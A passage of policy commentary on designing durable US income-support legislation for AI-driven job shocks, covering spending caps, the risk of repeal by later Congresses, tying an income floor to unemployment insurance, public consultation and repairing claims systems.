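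Seth Benzell, Fradkin's co-host, has the opposite worry about early action: he fears that politicians could use a modest proposal to justify a huge transfer scheme today. Marinescu replies that voters are free to want more. That is fair, but it will not reassure a legislator who supports only the modest version. A spending cap that Congress could raise only by a vote would be more reassuring, though it would have to be high enough to cover the first months of a severe shock.

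A later Congress could repeal the law after it passes. In the earlier example of preparing for fast change, preparation was better than building everything at once only if the second stage had at least an 83 percent chance of going ahead. Five Congresses sit over ten years, so for the law to have an 83 percent chance of lasting that long, each would need about a 96 percent chance of leaving it in place. That is hard to achieve for a rule that pays nobody in normal times, such as a conditional tax or a dormant basic income.

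Measures with regular recipients are harder to remove. Alaska's dividend has lasted for decades, while Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few people and Congress let it lapse. The income floor would fall between them, with perhaps a million recipients at any time. Congress could protect it better by writing it into the unemployment insurance law as the last stage of a benefit that most workers might one day need. A separate AI programme would be easier to cut when AI dropped out of the news.

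Decisions about who gets what would also last longer if more people had a say in them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* argues that public deliberation should shape how governments share wealth from AI, and the group has worked with the Windfall Trust on a public consultation about it. Consulting the public could show which trade-offs voters accept, such as a lower floor that covers more people, before a crisis forces legislators to guess.

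If Congress passes only one part of the combination, repairing the claims systems is probably the best choice. It does not require agreement about AI, and any emergency programme a later Congress improvised would go through the same offices.
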